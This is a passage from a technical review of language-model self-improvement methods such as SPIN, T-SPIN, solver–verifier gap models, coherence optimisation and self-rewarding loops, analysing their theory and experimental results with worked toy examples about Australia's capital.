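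| SPIN, GSM8K | 37.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| SPACE, GSM8K | 37.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

They explain that SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between two responses. If the policy's response becomes identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the policy does, so every policy is optimal and training can drift.

This is true of a pair of identical responses, but not of the whole loss. When the two distributions match, only the linear loss becomes completely flat. The logistic loss still penalises any move away from the current policy, because two separate draws for a prompt usually differ.

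SPACE replaces the comparison with a classification task. The model estimates separately for each response whether the response is a demonstration or the model's own output, using the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one. One exact round moves the policy to π_data, and Wang and colleagues prove that it stays there. But SPIN with β = 1 and the logistic loss has both properties too, so the exact theory is no reason to prefer SPACE.

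Another of their measurements seems to explain this better. During the first round of SPIN, the gap between the two responses widened while the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell. This is likelihood displacement again, and it means the policy was becoming less likely to write the responses it was supposed to imitate. Under SPACE, which has a separate term for demonstrations, their reward rose. Li and colleagues also found that SPIN's gradients fell from around 10⁴ to around 10⁻⁴, while its rewards grew far larger than SPIF's. The loss seems to have gone flat because the two responses were too easy to tell apart, rather than too similar.

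SPIN's GSM8K score falls, rises and falls again. Overshooting would produce this pattern, but noise could too. In Li and colleagues' tests with five random seeds, SPIN's average on Qwen3-4B rose slowly through all three rounds, so the decline is not inevitable.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents T-SPIN, which adds a second comparison, in which the current policy's response should beat one from the initial policy. This comparison still provides a signal when the current responses are as good as the demonstrations.

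T-SPIN also drops the reference policy, because a response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. Under SPIN, the demonstrations had higher rewards than the policy's own responses but lower log-probabilities. The researchers report that T-SPIN outperforms SPIN, remains stable across rounds, and matches or beats supervised fine-tuning with a quarter of the demonstrations.

However, those changes move the end point. In the two-city example, with log-probability as the score and equal weight on the two comparisons, exact T-SPIN updates settle at a 72% probability for Canberra instead of 80%. Near the target, the comparison between demonstrations and current responses now pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, while the other comparison pulls it away from the initial policy. The policy stops where these pulls balance, so the end point depends on where it started.

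### What the demonstrations cap

With exact updates and β above ½, SPIN converges to the demonstrators' mixture of answers from any starting policy that gives each of those answers nonzero probability. In the example, the final policy still outputs "Sydney" 20% of the time. Iterated DPO under a true reward would continue until the policy always output "Canberra". A loop that rewards the policy's own log-probability would end with the policy always outputting "Sydney", because that answer starts with a probability of 60%.

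Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well a policy can perform. Li and colleagues argue the same about self-play on demonstrations in general, and they found that SPIF's scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. That plateau is consistent with such a limit, but it could have other causes.

The cap applies to the distribution, but a score computed from it can still exceed the demonstrators' score. If the finished policy in the example always gives its most probable answer, it outputs "Canberra" every time and is more accurate than the demonstrators.

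A stronger language model, rather than humans, set the ceiling for SPIN in these experiments. SPIN was learning to imitate UltraChat dialogues generated by OpenAI's Turbo models, although Chen and colleagues describe these demonstrations as human-annotated. Further outside information still helped after the fourth round, when DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 raised the average score from 63.16 to 64.05 and TruthfulQA by five points.

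Chen and colleagues suggest getting past the ceiling with a target distribution that changes during training. If a better source supplies the new demonstrations, the ceiling rises to that source's level. But we can no longer use the theorem to predict where the loop ends if the policy generates them itself.

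## Where a self-judge's information could come from

When a policy picks its own training targets, the picks can improve it only if they depend on quality. By the data-processing inequality, any information about quality that a closed loop uses must already be in the starting model's weights. It could be there because the model judges responses better than it writes them, or because its answers to different questions carry information about one another.

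### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model gains by filtering its own responses. Let u be the true quality of a response and w the weight that the model's own judgement gives it, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The *generation–verification gap* is the average quality after weighting minus the average quality before. For a single prompt, this equals

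$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w]} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w]}$$

If quality means correctness, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted responses minus the accuracy of all responses. It is positive exactly when the model's judgement correlates positively with correctness over the responses it writes.

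Suppose the policy answers "Canberra" 30% of the time. As a judge, it accepts "Canberra" 80% of the time and any other city 40% of the time. Then 46% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 16 points. If the judge instead accepted "Sydney" 80% of the time and the other two cities 40% of the time, only 20% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gap of −10 points.

Exact training on the accepted responses raises accuracy by the size of the gap. With the first judge, accuracy rises from 30% to 46%, then 63%, then 77% over three rounds. The gap eventually shrinks towards zero because few wrong answers remain to filter out, even though the judge is as good as before. We therefore can't tell from a closing gap whether the loop has succeeded or the judge has got worse.

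There are good reasons to expect a gap on some tasks. Checking a response can be easier than writing it; for example, checking a route through a network can be easier than finding one. The judge also has the whole response as input, while the writer has to choose each token before the rest exists. But computing the gap requires the true quality u, so researchers can measure it only where they already know the answers.

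### Solver and verifier as coupled equations

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces accuracy with a quantity that can be measured without an answer key. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt and scores each one between 0 and 1. It discards those that score below a threshold and, from the rest, keeps the one with the highest log-probability per token. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses then produces the next model.

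The *solver uncertainty* U_s is the average of −log π(y|x) over ordinary responses, one per prompt. The *verifier uncertainty* U_v is the same average over the kept responses. With G = U_s − U_v as the gap, the model of training is

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a_s E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -a_v E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

Here t counts epochs, a_s and a_v are speeds with a_s > a_v, and E is a "potential energy" that grows with the gap. Sun and colleagues borrow the idea from physics and describe the equations as phenomenological, meaning that they summarise observed behaviour without deriving it from how networks learn. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for G alone, with the solution

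$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \delta\, e^{-k(a_s-a_v)t}, \qquad \delta = G(0)-\frac{b}{k}$$

Both uncertainties fall exponentially at this same rate, and the solver's limit is

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_s(0) - \frac{a_s}{a_s-a_v}\,\delta$$

For example, let U_s start at 40 and U_v at 30, with k = 1, b = 0, a_s = 0.3 and a_v = 0.1. After five epochs, the uncertainties are 30.5 and 26.8, and both eventually converge to 25. If U_v starts at 28, the limit is 22, which fits the intuition that a better judge allows more improvement.

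Oddly, the formula also implies that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If the verifier stays at 30 but the solver starts at 42, the solver's limit falls to 24. This explains why the paper gives two values for the effect of a wider initial gap on the limit. The value in the appendix is for a fixed solver starting point, and the value in the main text is correct if the verifier's starting point is fixed instead. For some settings the limit is negative, which is impossible for an average of −log π.

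For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fitted ten epochs of uncertainty measurements with R² above 0.9, and the fits on other models were also close. But the equations have enough free constants to reproduce any two exponential curves that fall at the same rate, provided the solver's falls further. A good fit therefore supports the exponential shape but doesn't show that the gap drives the change. The equations would fit equally well if both curves leveled off together for another reason, such as fewer remaining prompts to learn from.

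Sun and colleagues also fitted three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The version with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had the largest initial gap and a fitted solver speed of 146.3, compared with 16.0 for the version that had already been through mathematics training and reinforcement learning. They interpret the lower speed as saturation near the capability limit.

### Uncertainty measures confidence

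The definition of U_s doesn't refer to a correct answer. Its average over samples is the policy's entropy, which entropy minimisation uses as its only reward. The policy with Sydney at 50%, Canberra at 30% and Melbourne at 20% has an entropy of 1.03. When sharpening pushes Sydney to 98%, entropy falls to about 0.1. This counts as a large gain in "solver capability", although accuracy has fallen from 30% to below 2%.

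The verifier mixes two signals. The prompted score could carry information about correctness, but the final choice among the accepted responses rewards log-probability.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and accuracy are different concepts, and defend using uncertainty in place of accuracy by citing correlations measured during training. On GSM8K, the correlation between solver uncertainty and accuracy was between −0.96 and −0.99 for all four models. But for Phi-3.5-mini on the MATH problems, it was about +0.17, indistinguishable from zero.

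Strong correlations are easy to get here because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. With true/false judging, Phi-3-mini's accuracy and uncertainty on MATH had a correlation of −0.90, yet after several epochs they fell together. Sun and colleagues suggest that training had picked wrong answers that had low uncertainty. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the kept responses became less accurate than ordinary ones after eight epochs, so the gap, in Song and colleagues' terms, had turned negative.

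Accuracy often rose substantially. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH training problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K training problems. But the chance that at least one of many sampled responses to a problem was correct fell slightly over training. One would expect both results from sharpening.

Sun and colleagues also applied the framework to outside data. They replaced some of the kept responses with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, and derived that only the total amount of outside data matters, not when training uses it. Their derivation assumes that each epoch uses a small share of this data, but one of the schedules they tested used all of it in the first epoch. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.2% without outside data, 53.5% when training used it early and 51.3% when training used it late. Early use therefore gained 4.3 points and late use 2.1, so timing did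 make a difference in this test.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, look for the information in whole sets of answers. Take a list of questions and choose one answer to each. The *coherence* of this answer set is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives the answers when it sees them one after another:

$$\chi(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

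For a model that updates its predictions by Bayes' rule, this is the log of the joint probability of all the answers, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. A language model can take the earlier answers as examples in its prompt or train on them, and in either case the order matters somewhat.

Their two-question example asks which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. The model's joint probabilities are:

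| | Burgers: mayonnaise | Burgers: mustard | Burgers: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Fries: ketchup | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Fries: other | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Asked about burgers alone, the model gives mustard 35% and mayonnaise 30%. Answering each question separately therefore misses the most probable pair, mayonnaise on both, which has a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

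With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check them all. Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly picks one question and redraws its answer given all the others. In the long run, it visits each answer set in proportion to the set's joint probability raised to a power ω. (The paper calls this power β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) When ω is large, the sampler mostly visits the most coherent sets.

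The sampler can take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. If we change each zero in the table to 0.1% and lower the 17.5% entries to 17.4% to compensate, the sampler with ω = 1 needs about 700 steps on average to get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both. With ω = 4, mayonnaise on both should eventually appear 69% of the time, but the sampler needs nearly four billion steps to reach it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of fast convergence.

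### Description length and what the theorem proves

An efficient code describes an outcome of probability p in −log₂ p bits. Negated coherence is therefore the length, up to rounding, of the shortest description of the answer set under the model. Coherent sets are compressible because each answer helps to predict the others.

Short descriptions help with generalisation because there are few of them. At most 2^L answer sets have descriptions of L bits, so if one of them matches many known labels, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. With N randomly chosen labelled questions, Qiu and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on the labelled questions differs from accuracy on all questions by at most

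$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for every answer set at once. If the set takes 100 bits and there are 10,000 labels, the bound at δ = 5% is about 10 points. If each of 10,000 answers costs one extra bit, the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless. Without labels there is no bound at all.

The main theorem, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner that picks the answer set with the highest accuracy on the labels minus this penalty, where any probability distribution 𝒫 over answer sets may define the description length. Write Λ for log₂(1/δ). For any distribution 𝒬 over answer sets, the learner's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

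$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{N\Lambda}}\,\Big(H(\mathcal{Q}) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})\Big)$$

up to a small correction, where H is entropy. (The published formula has the wrong sign for H, which contradicts its own proof but doesn't change which 𝒫 is best.) If 𝒬 is the distribution that generates the true answers, the bound is highest when 𝒫 is as close to it as possible. Qiu and colleagues then argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation anyone has. That last step is an assumption about language models and not part of the proof.

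The theorem requires Λ to be much larger than the average description length (the quantity in the large brackets), which makes the result much weaker than it sounds. The ratio of the last term to the middle one is the average description length divided by Λ, so the choice of 𝒫 affects only a minor part of the bound. For example, with an average description of 1,000 bits, Λ = 10,000 and two million labels, the middle term lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 10 points and the last term lowers it by 1 point. The guarantee also allows a failure probability of only 2^−10,000, which is far stricter than anyone needs. Qiu and colleagues warn that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare it with other regularisers.

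A closed loop has no term for accuracy on labels. To connect the theorem to such loops, Qiu and colleagues start from an identity. Let A be the new answers and B the labelled answers the model has already learned. Then

$$\log P(A\mid B) + \log P(B) = \log P(A) + \log P(B\mid A)$$

Since P(B) is fixed, the most coherent new answers are those that are plausible in themselves and make the old labels likely. Old labels can thus guide new answers without appearing in the objective. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this gives the same result as the regularised learner when the number of unlabelled questions is comparable to the effective number of similar labelled ones, but their argument relies on two approximations they don't prove.

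### What bootstrapping does and does not optimise

In *simple bootstrapping*, the model answers one question, adds the answer to its context or training data, and moves on to the next. Qiu and colleagues prove that its results approach those of coherence sampling as ω approaches 1, with an error proportional to |ω − 1|. At ω = 1 the results are identical, but both methods then draw from the model's own joint distribution without favouring coherent sets. For a Bayesian model, each answer then has the same probability as if the question were asked alone, so expected accuracy doesn't change.

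When ω is not 1, bootstrapping can change a probability in the opposite direction from coherence sampling. In the sauce example with ω = 2, coherence sampling raises the probability of the pair with mayonnaise on both from 30% to 42%, while bootstrapping lowers it to 27% because it squares the probabilities for the first question before considering the second. Lowering the sampling temperature differs from power sampling in the same way.

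The proof also assumes that predictions converge to the same limit whatever the earlier answers were, which keeps the error from growing with the number of questions. This excludes the most interesting cases, in which the model's later answers stay consistent with an early one.

Debate fits the framework exactly, but only because of how Qiu and colleagues define debate. Two debaters who take turns replying to each other are doing Gibbs sampling on two "questions", why a claim is right and why it is wrong. This produces a pair of arguments that fit together, but it doesn't determine which debater is right.

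A third method, internal coherence maximisation, scores each answer given all the others, including later ones. Suppose two answers always occur together, but the pair has a probability of only 1%. The pair's coherence is −6.6, but this method scores it zero, the highest possible value, because each answer is certain given the other.

### Early experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. In the main one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, mean accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% at the best setting, and on held-out questions it rose from about 30% to 40%. Accuracy within a run peaked at 45.9% on average, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. Sampling only from the current examples sometimes led to collapse, so they drew half the samples from the original context.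 Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompting, so some of the gain may come from a better answer format.

Another experiment used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score mathematics solutions by GPT-5. Some were honest attempts, and others came from a prompt asking for convincing but incorrect solutions. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher log-probabilities, but the ranking reversed when the score was based on how much related solutions helped to predict one another. This is good evidence that joint predictions can contain information that separate scores don't, though solutions written to deceive may be easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

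A third experiment shows that coherence can also select for style. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup where this effect was clearest.

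### Projecting onto consistent answers

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) uses "coherence" for a simpler property. A model is coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. The paper's method replaces the starting model π₀ with the closest coherent model π̂. Any Bregman divergence, such as the KL divergence, can serve as the distance.

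If the ideal model π* is itself coherent and belongs to the allowed class, then, averaged over prompts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Moving a model to the nearest point of a convex set brings it closer to every point in that set, including the ideal model.

Suppose a model chooses only between Canberra and Sydney, and answers "Canberra" 30% of the time to one wording of the question and 60% of the time to another, equally common wording. The KL projection takes the geometric mean of the two distributions and rescales it, which gives Canberra 44.5% for both wordings. The average divergence from the correct answer, Canberra, falls from 0.857 to 0.810, as the theorem guarantees. But the model's most probable answer to the second wording changes from Canberra to Sydney,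 so its most probable answer is now wrong for both wordings.

The divergence from "always Sydney" falls by exactly the same amount, 0.048. The projection brings the model closer to every coherent alternative, true or false, because the only information it adds is that the two prompts mean the same thing. In a closed loop, the model would have to supply that information itself. Once the answers agree, another projection changes nothing.

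Mohri and colleagues also consider the case where the ideal model isn't quite coherent, for example because someone has wrongly paired "capital" with "largest city". Improvement is still certain if the ideal model is close enough to the coherent set. But for the KL divergence, if probabilities can be as low as 1%, the ideal model's distance from that set must be less than about 1/40,000 of the distance the projection moved.

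Mohri and colleagues' general guarantee for a limited sample of prompts contains a term that more data does not reduce. The guarantee ensures improvement only if the projection covers more than half the distance from the starting model to the ideal one. In the two-wording example, the projection covers about 6% of that distance. They obtain better guarantees under extra conditions on the divergence.

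### A consistent set of false answers

All these accounts face the same difficulty when a model is consistently wrong. Take three questions: what Australia's capital is, where its parliament meets, and where most foreign embassies are. Canberra is the right answer to all three. Let the model's joint distribution be:

| Answers | Probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney three times | 50% | 1.00 bit |
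| Canberra three times | 30% | 1.74 bits |
| Each of the six mixed sets | 3.3% | 4.91 bits |

Coherence optimisation picks Sydney three times. Projection changes nothing if the model answers every paraphrase the same way. Filtering with a judge that accepts each answer as often as the model would give it lowers accuracy from 40% to 31%, so the generation–verification gap is negative. Solver uncertainty falls as the model settles on Sydney, which counts as an improvement by that measure.

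Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining already gives the model enough information to make most false answer sets incoherent. They require the true answer set to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. In this example, the average is 2.00 bits and the true set takes 1.74, so the condition holds, but the method still picks Sydney. Coherence optimisation finds the truth only if the true set is the most coherent.

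More questions can help if the model predicts their answers less well from the false story than from the true one. Suppose that each further answer has a probability of 95% if Canberra is the capital, but at most 60% if Sydney is, because few training texts work out the false version in detail. After two further questions, the Canberra set has a joint probability of 27% and the best Sydney set has at most 18%, so the method switches to Canberra without outside help. A popular myth would be harder to detect, because the training texts may contain as much about its details as about the facts.

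A reliable outside answer helps much more. If someone fixes the answer to the parliament question as "Canberra", the probability of Canberra for all three questions rises from 30% to 75%. If the fixed answer is "Sydney", the probability of Sydney for all three rises to 83%. Coherence spreads information from one question to the others, whether or not it is correct. Qiu and colleagues' historical example, the moral defence of slavery, also depends on new information from outside, since they describe such ideologies as failing against "incoming observations".

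### Claimed limits on closed self-training

Some researchers argue that self-training without outside information must eventually degrade a model. Hector Zenil (2026) analyses a sequence of models, each trained on a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output. He argues that as the outside share falls to zero, the models lose diversity and their representation of the truth drifts at random.

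The effect is easy to reproduce in a loop that uses only imitation. Each round samples n answers from the policy, and the next policy copies their frequencies. The expected probability of every answer stays the same, but the chance that two random answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, that chance halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually only one answer remains, and if Canberra started at 30%, it has a 30% chance of being that answer.

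This argument holds only if the share of outside data falls to zero. If 5% of each training set comes from an outside source that answers "Canberra" 80% of the time, the policy's expected accuracy approaches 80%, and the gap between its starting accuracy and 80% shrinks by nine-tenths in 45 rounds.

It also assumes that the loop doesn't select answers by quality. The judge that accepts "Canberra" twice as often as other cities raises accuracy in every exact round, even though the judge is imperfect and no new information enters from outside. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the starting model already contained the judge's preference for the right answer.

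Zenil also argues that training with an imperfect verifier leads to a similar collapse. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. With a fixed judge and exact updates, the policy ends at the response the judge accepts most often, so a judge can make many mistakes and still lead the policy to the right answer. But even a single blind spot can lead it to a wrong one. If the judge accepts some nonsensical response slightly more often than "Canberra", the policy eventually converges to that response, as it could under DICE's exact updates. Retraining the judge on its own verdicts wouldn't help, because those verdicts mark the nonsensical response correct more often than they mark "Canberra" correct.

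## What experiments on trained models show

The most useful experiments change one part of a self-ranked loop and keep the rest the same. For instance, researchers can replace the model's own labels with correct ones, or freeze the judge while the policy keeps training.

### Freezing the judge

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does both. In its loop, one model writes five responses to each question and gives each a yes-or-no verdict. DPO on the resulting pairs then updates the weights the model uses both to answer and to judge. *Answer quality* is the share of responses accepted by GPT-5, which serves as the outside standard, and *self-reward fidelity* is the share on which the model's verdict matches GPT-5's.

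On a safety task, Llama-3.1-8B started at 89.9% quality and 84.8% fidelity. Three ordinary rounds raised quality to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%. When the researchers corrected some of the model's wrong verdicts, quality reached 95.6%.

They also turned some correct first-round verdicts into wrong ones and continued from the damaged update in two ways. In one, the current model went on judging its own responses. In the other, a frozen copy of the starting model did the judging. Nobody altered any labels after the first round. The table gives changes in answer quality, in percentage points:

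| Fidelity of first-round labels | All three rounds | Round 1 | Rounds 2–3, changing judge | Rounds 2–3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The round 1 figures come from subtraction, which is valid only if the totals describe the same runs. At a fidelity of 76.3%, the damaged first update still improved the answers slightly. The loop then lost seven points without further interference, while the policy with the frozen judge lost almost nothing. Most of the harm therefore came from the bad labels' effect on the judge, and a test after one round would have missed it.

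Letting the judge change raised its fidelity by six points, as Yuan and colleagues intended with their shared network, but barely improved the policy's answers. With unaltered labels, the policy reached 91.5% with the frozen judge, 0.7 points below its result with the changing judge. These are single runs, so even that difference could be noise.

A judge can also have high fidelity without being able to tell good responses from bad ones. When 89.9% of responses are acceptable, a judge that approves 94% of them at random agrees with GPT-5 about 84.8% of the time, the same fidelity Llama-3.1-8B had at the start. Training depends on how much more often the judge approves good responses than bad ones, as in the generation–verification gap.

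### Answer keys on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-labels with an answer key. In the puzzles it uses, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model has to work out which people are liars. A program checks the answer exactly. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times, and the researchers discarded solutions on which its verdicts were too divided. They trained the model with DPO on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

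In a second version, the model also criticised and revised its solutions, and each pair consisted of a rejected solution and the revision the model accepted. The last column compares the better self-labelled result with the gain from one round using the answer key.

| Model | Start | Self-labels, best setting | Self-labels with revision | Answer key | Share of answer-key gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
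| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% with revision, 51.1% without | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Self-labels improved the 4B model by about 31% in relative terms. The 1B model improved slightly at one of four threshold settings for discarding solutions and lost accuracy at the other three.

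The gains were smaller on material that is harder to check. Qi and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B on OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open scientific questions. Its score on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, but its GSM8K score did not improve. The researchers suspect that the model cannot reliably recognise plausible but flawed reasoning, though they could not separate this from the effect of changing the prompts.

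### Early gains, then a plateau

Almost every account predicts that gains shrink over the rounds. These accounts include exact sharpening, the bound of Fu and colleagues, the uncertainty curves of Sun and colleagues, and the theory of SPIN. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

In the puzzle experiment, Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three self-labelled rounds. However, each round's figure is the best result from several thresholds. In the third round, the other three thresholds all gave less than the second round's best of 43.3%, so the gains had probably stopped after two rounds.

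Wang et al., who developed CREAM, likewise note that gains in models of about 7 billion parameters may diminish after several rounds, and suggest that errors in the reward accumulate. With Llama-3, plain self-rewarding that ranked responses by the DPO reward moved the average over five tests from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. When the model was instead prompted to judge the responses, the average fell to 77.6% and then 77.2%. CREAM's consistency weighting raised it to 81.7% and then 83.4%. That improvement fits their explanation, though unreliable rankings could cause the same problem without errors accumulating.

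Accuracy also levels off in loops with correct labels. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B for five iterations on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The models wrote the solutions, and known answers determined which were correct. Accuracy stopped rising, or fell slightly, after four or five iterations. A plateau is therefore not evidence that a closed loop has used up the information in its starting model.

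The puzzle experiment also produced a result that the generation–verification account does not easily explain. In a test on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the original 4B model accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the incorrect ones. After one self-labelled round, it accepted 62% and 18%. Combined with its accuracy on two- and three-person puzzles, these rates imply that the generation–verification gap grew from about 5 to 18 points. Yet the second round improved accuracy on those puzzles by only 3.3 points, compared with 8.9 in the first. The sample is small, but the slowdown does not seem to be caused by the model getting worse at judging solutions. Reusing the same puzzles in every round may be part of the reason.

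Behavior after the plateau is more informative, because a loop at a stable fixed point should stay there. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 rounds of a method called R-Zero, run on Qwen3-4B-Base with MATH problems. One part of R-Zero writes questions and another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, and the paper dates the decline from round 9.

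Exact updates on fixed questions should lead to a plateau without a decline, whereas the shared parameters in Ding's model could cause a decline. Another possible cause in R-Zero is that the questions change every round. R-Zero rewards the question writer most when about half of the answers agree, and a majority of that size is probably less reliable than a near-unanimous one. The run does not distinguish between these two possible causes.

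Wang and colleagues propose a measure that would have given an early warning. They fit a small language model to one round's questions and answers and check how much worse it predicts the next round's. The difference reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak.

However, the measure tracks novelty, not quality. If the policy that gives three cities 50%, 30% and 20% is sharpened once with β = 1, the measure is about −0.12 whether or not the city that gains probability is the right answer. A loop that sharpens towards correct answers would therefore trigger the warning while still improving.

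### The starting model

Huang and colleagues predict that the outcome depends on coverage, while according to the generation–verification account, it depends on how well the model judges. Fu and colleagues claim that repetition removes the influence of a poor start.

Zhu and colleagues tested two Llama models that come close to a controlled comparison of answering and judging. On the safety task, Llama-3.2-3B started with an answer quality of 88.6%, close to the 8B model's 89.9%, but its judging fidelity was only 71.8%, compared with 84.8%. After three ordinary rounds, the 8B model's answer quality had risen by two points, while the 3B model's had fallen to 45.4%. When the researchers corrected at least 30% of the 3B model's wrong verdicts, it improved for a round or two and then levelled off, so its poor judging caused the collapse.

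The puzzle results support the same conclusion. Poor coverage limits training with any labels, but bad judging matters only when the model labels its own solutions. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.3 points with labels from the answer key and 2.1 with its own, so it wrote enough correct solutions but could not pick them out. Gemma 3 1B had both problems. It gained only 4.7 points with the answer key, and as a judge it accepted 32% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones.

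Qi and colleagues suggest that self-labelling needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles. The evidence for that number is weak, because they tested no Gemma model with a starting accuracy between 7.8% and 31.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly from 17.3%. The results fit a minimum judging ability better than a minimum accuracy, although accuracy and judging ability usually rise together.

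Whether revision helped also depended on model size. For Gemma 3 4B, one revision step corrected 27 of 100 solutions and spoiled 12. For the 1B model, the two numbers were nearly equal, so revision mostly added noise.

The 3B model got worse with each ordinary round, and Gemma 3 4B did worse after three self-labelled rounds than after a single round with the answer key. None of these experiments supports the idea that more rounds overcome a poor start. They do not directly test Fu and colleagues' theorem, because these models judged through a prompt.

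The order of the two kinds of labels also mattered. On progressively harder puzzles, a self-labelled round could replace the first answer-key round but added little after one. A self-labelled round followed by an answer-key round took Gemma 3 4B to 53.3% accuracy, the same as two answer-key rounds. In the reverse order, the self-labelled round raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.0% at best, and lowered it at two of the four thresholds.

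### Errors that grow

DICE's exact update repeats its initial ranking mistakes in every round, and the drifting-taste model of Wei and colleagues predicts that a judge will come to accept the policy's errors. Sharpening by the starting model's fixed log-probability also strengthens wrong answers, but only on prompts where a wrong answer is already the most probable. This effect is too limited to explain why one round of bad labels eventually ruins a policy whose answers were mostly good.

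In the frozen-judge experiment, errors spread mainly when the judge changed with the policy. If they had grown because the policy repeated its own answers, they should have grown under the frozen judge too. This supports the accounts in which the reward changes with the policy and counts against treating the self-reward as fixed.

Zhu and colleagues also produced errors without altering labels, by selecting training questions on which the model's verdicts were least reliable. Llama-3.1-8B ended at 74.5% instead of 92.2%. After the first round, quality fell by another 12.9 points with the changing judge and rose by 0.3 points with the frozen one. When the run was extended to six rounds, quality fell to 41.4%, so the model did not correct itself. CREAM's weighting reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and the 3B model trained with CREAM fell to 56.4% even on ordinary questions.

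Zhu and colleagues attribute this growth to the weights the two jobs share. To test this explanation, they calculated which directions of change in the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed question–answer pairs, then removed half of each training update's component in those directions. On the unreliable questions, final quality rose from 74.5% to 85.2%. A control that removed random directions instead, with updates of matching size, reached 79.9%. About half of the benefit therefore came from smaller updates, and the rest from limiting changes to the model's verdicts.

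The calculation uses no outside labels, so it cannot distinguish harmful changes in the judge from useful ones. During ordinary training of the 8B model, it removed slightly more useful change than harmful change, and quality ended 0.3 points lower. For the unstable 3B model, the same method raised the result of ordinary training from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the model's starting quality.

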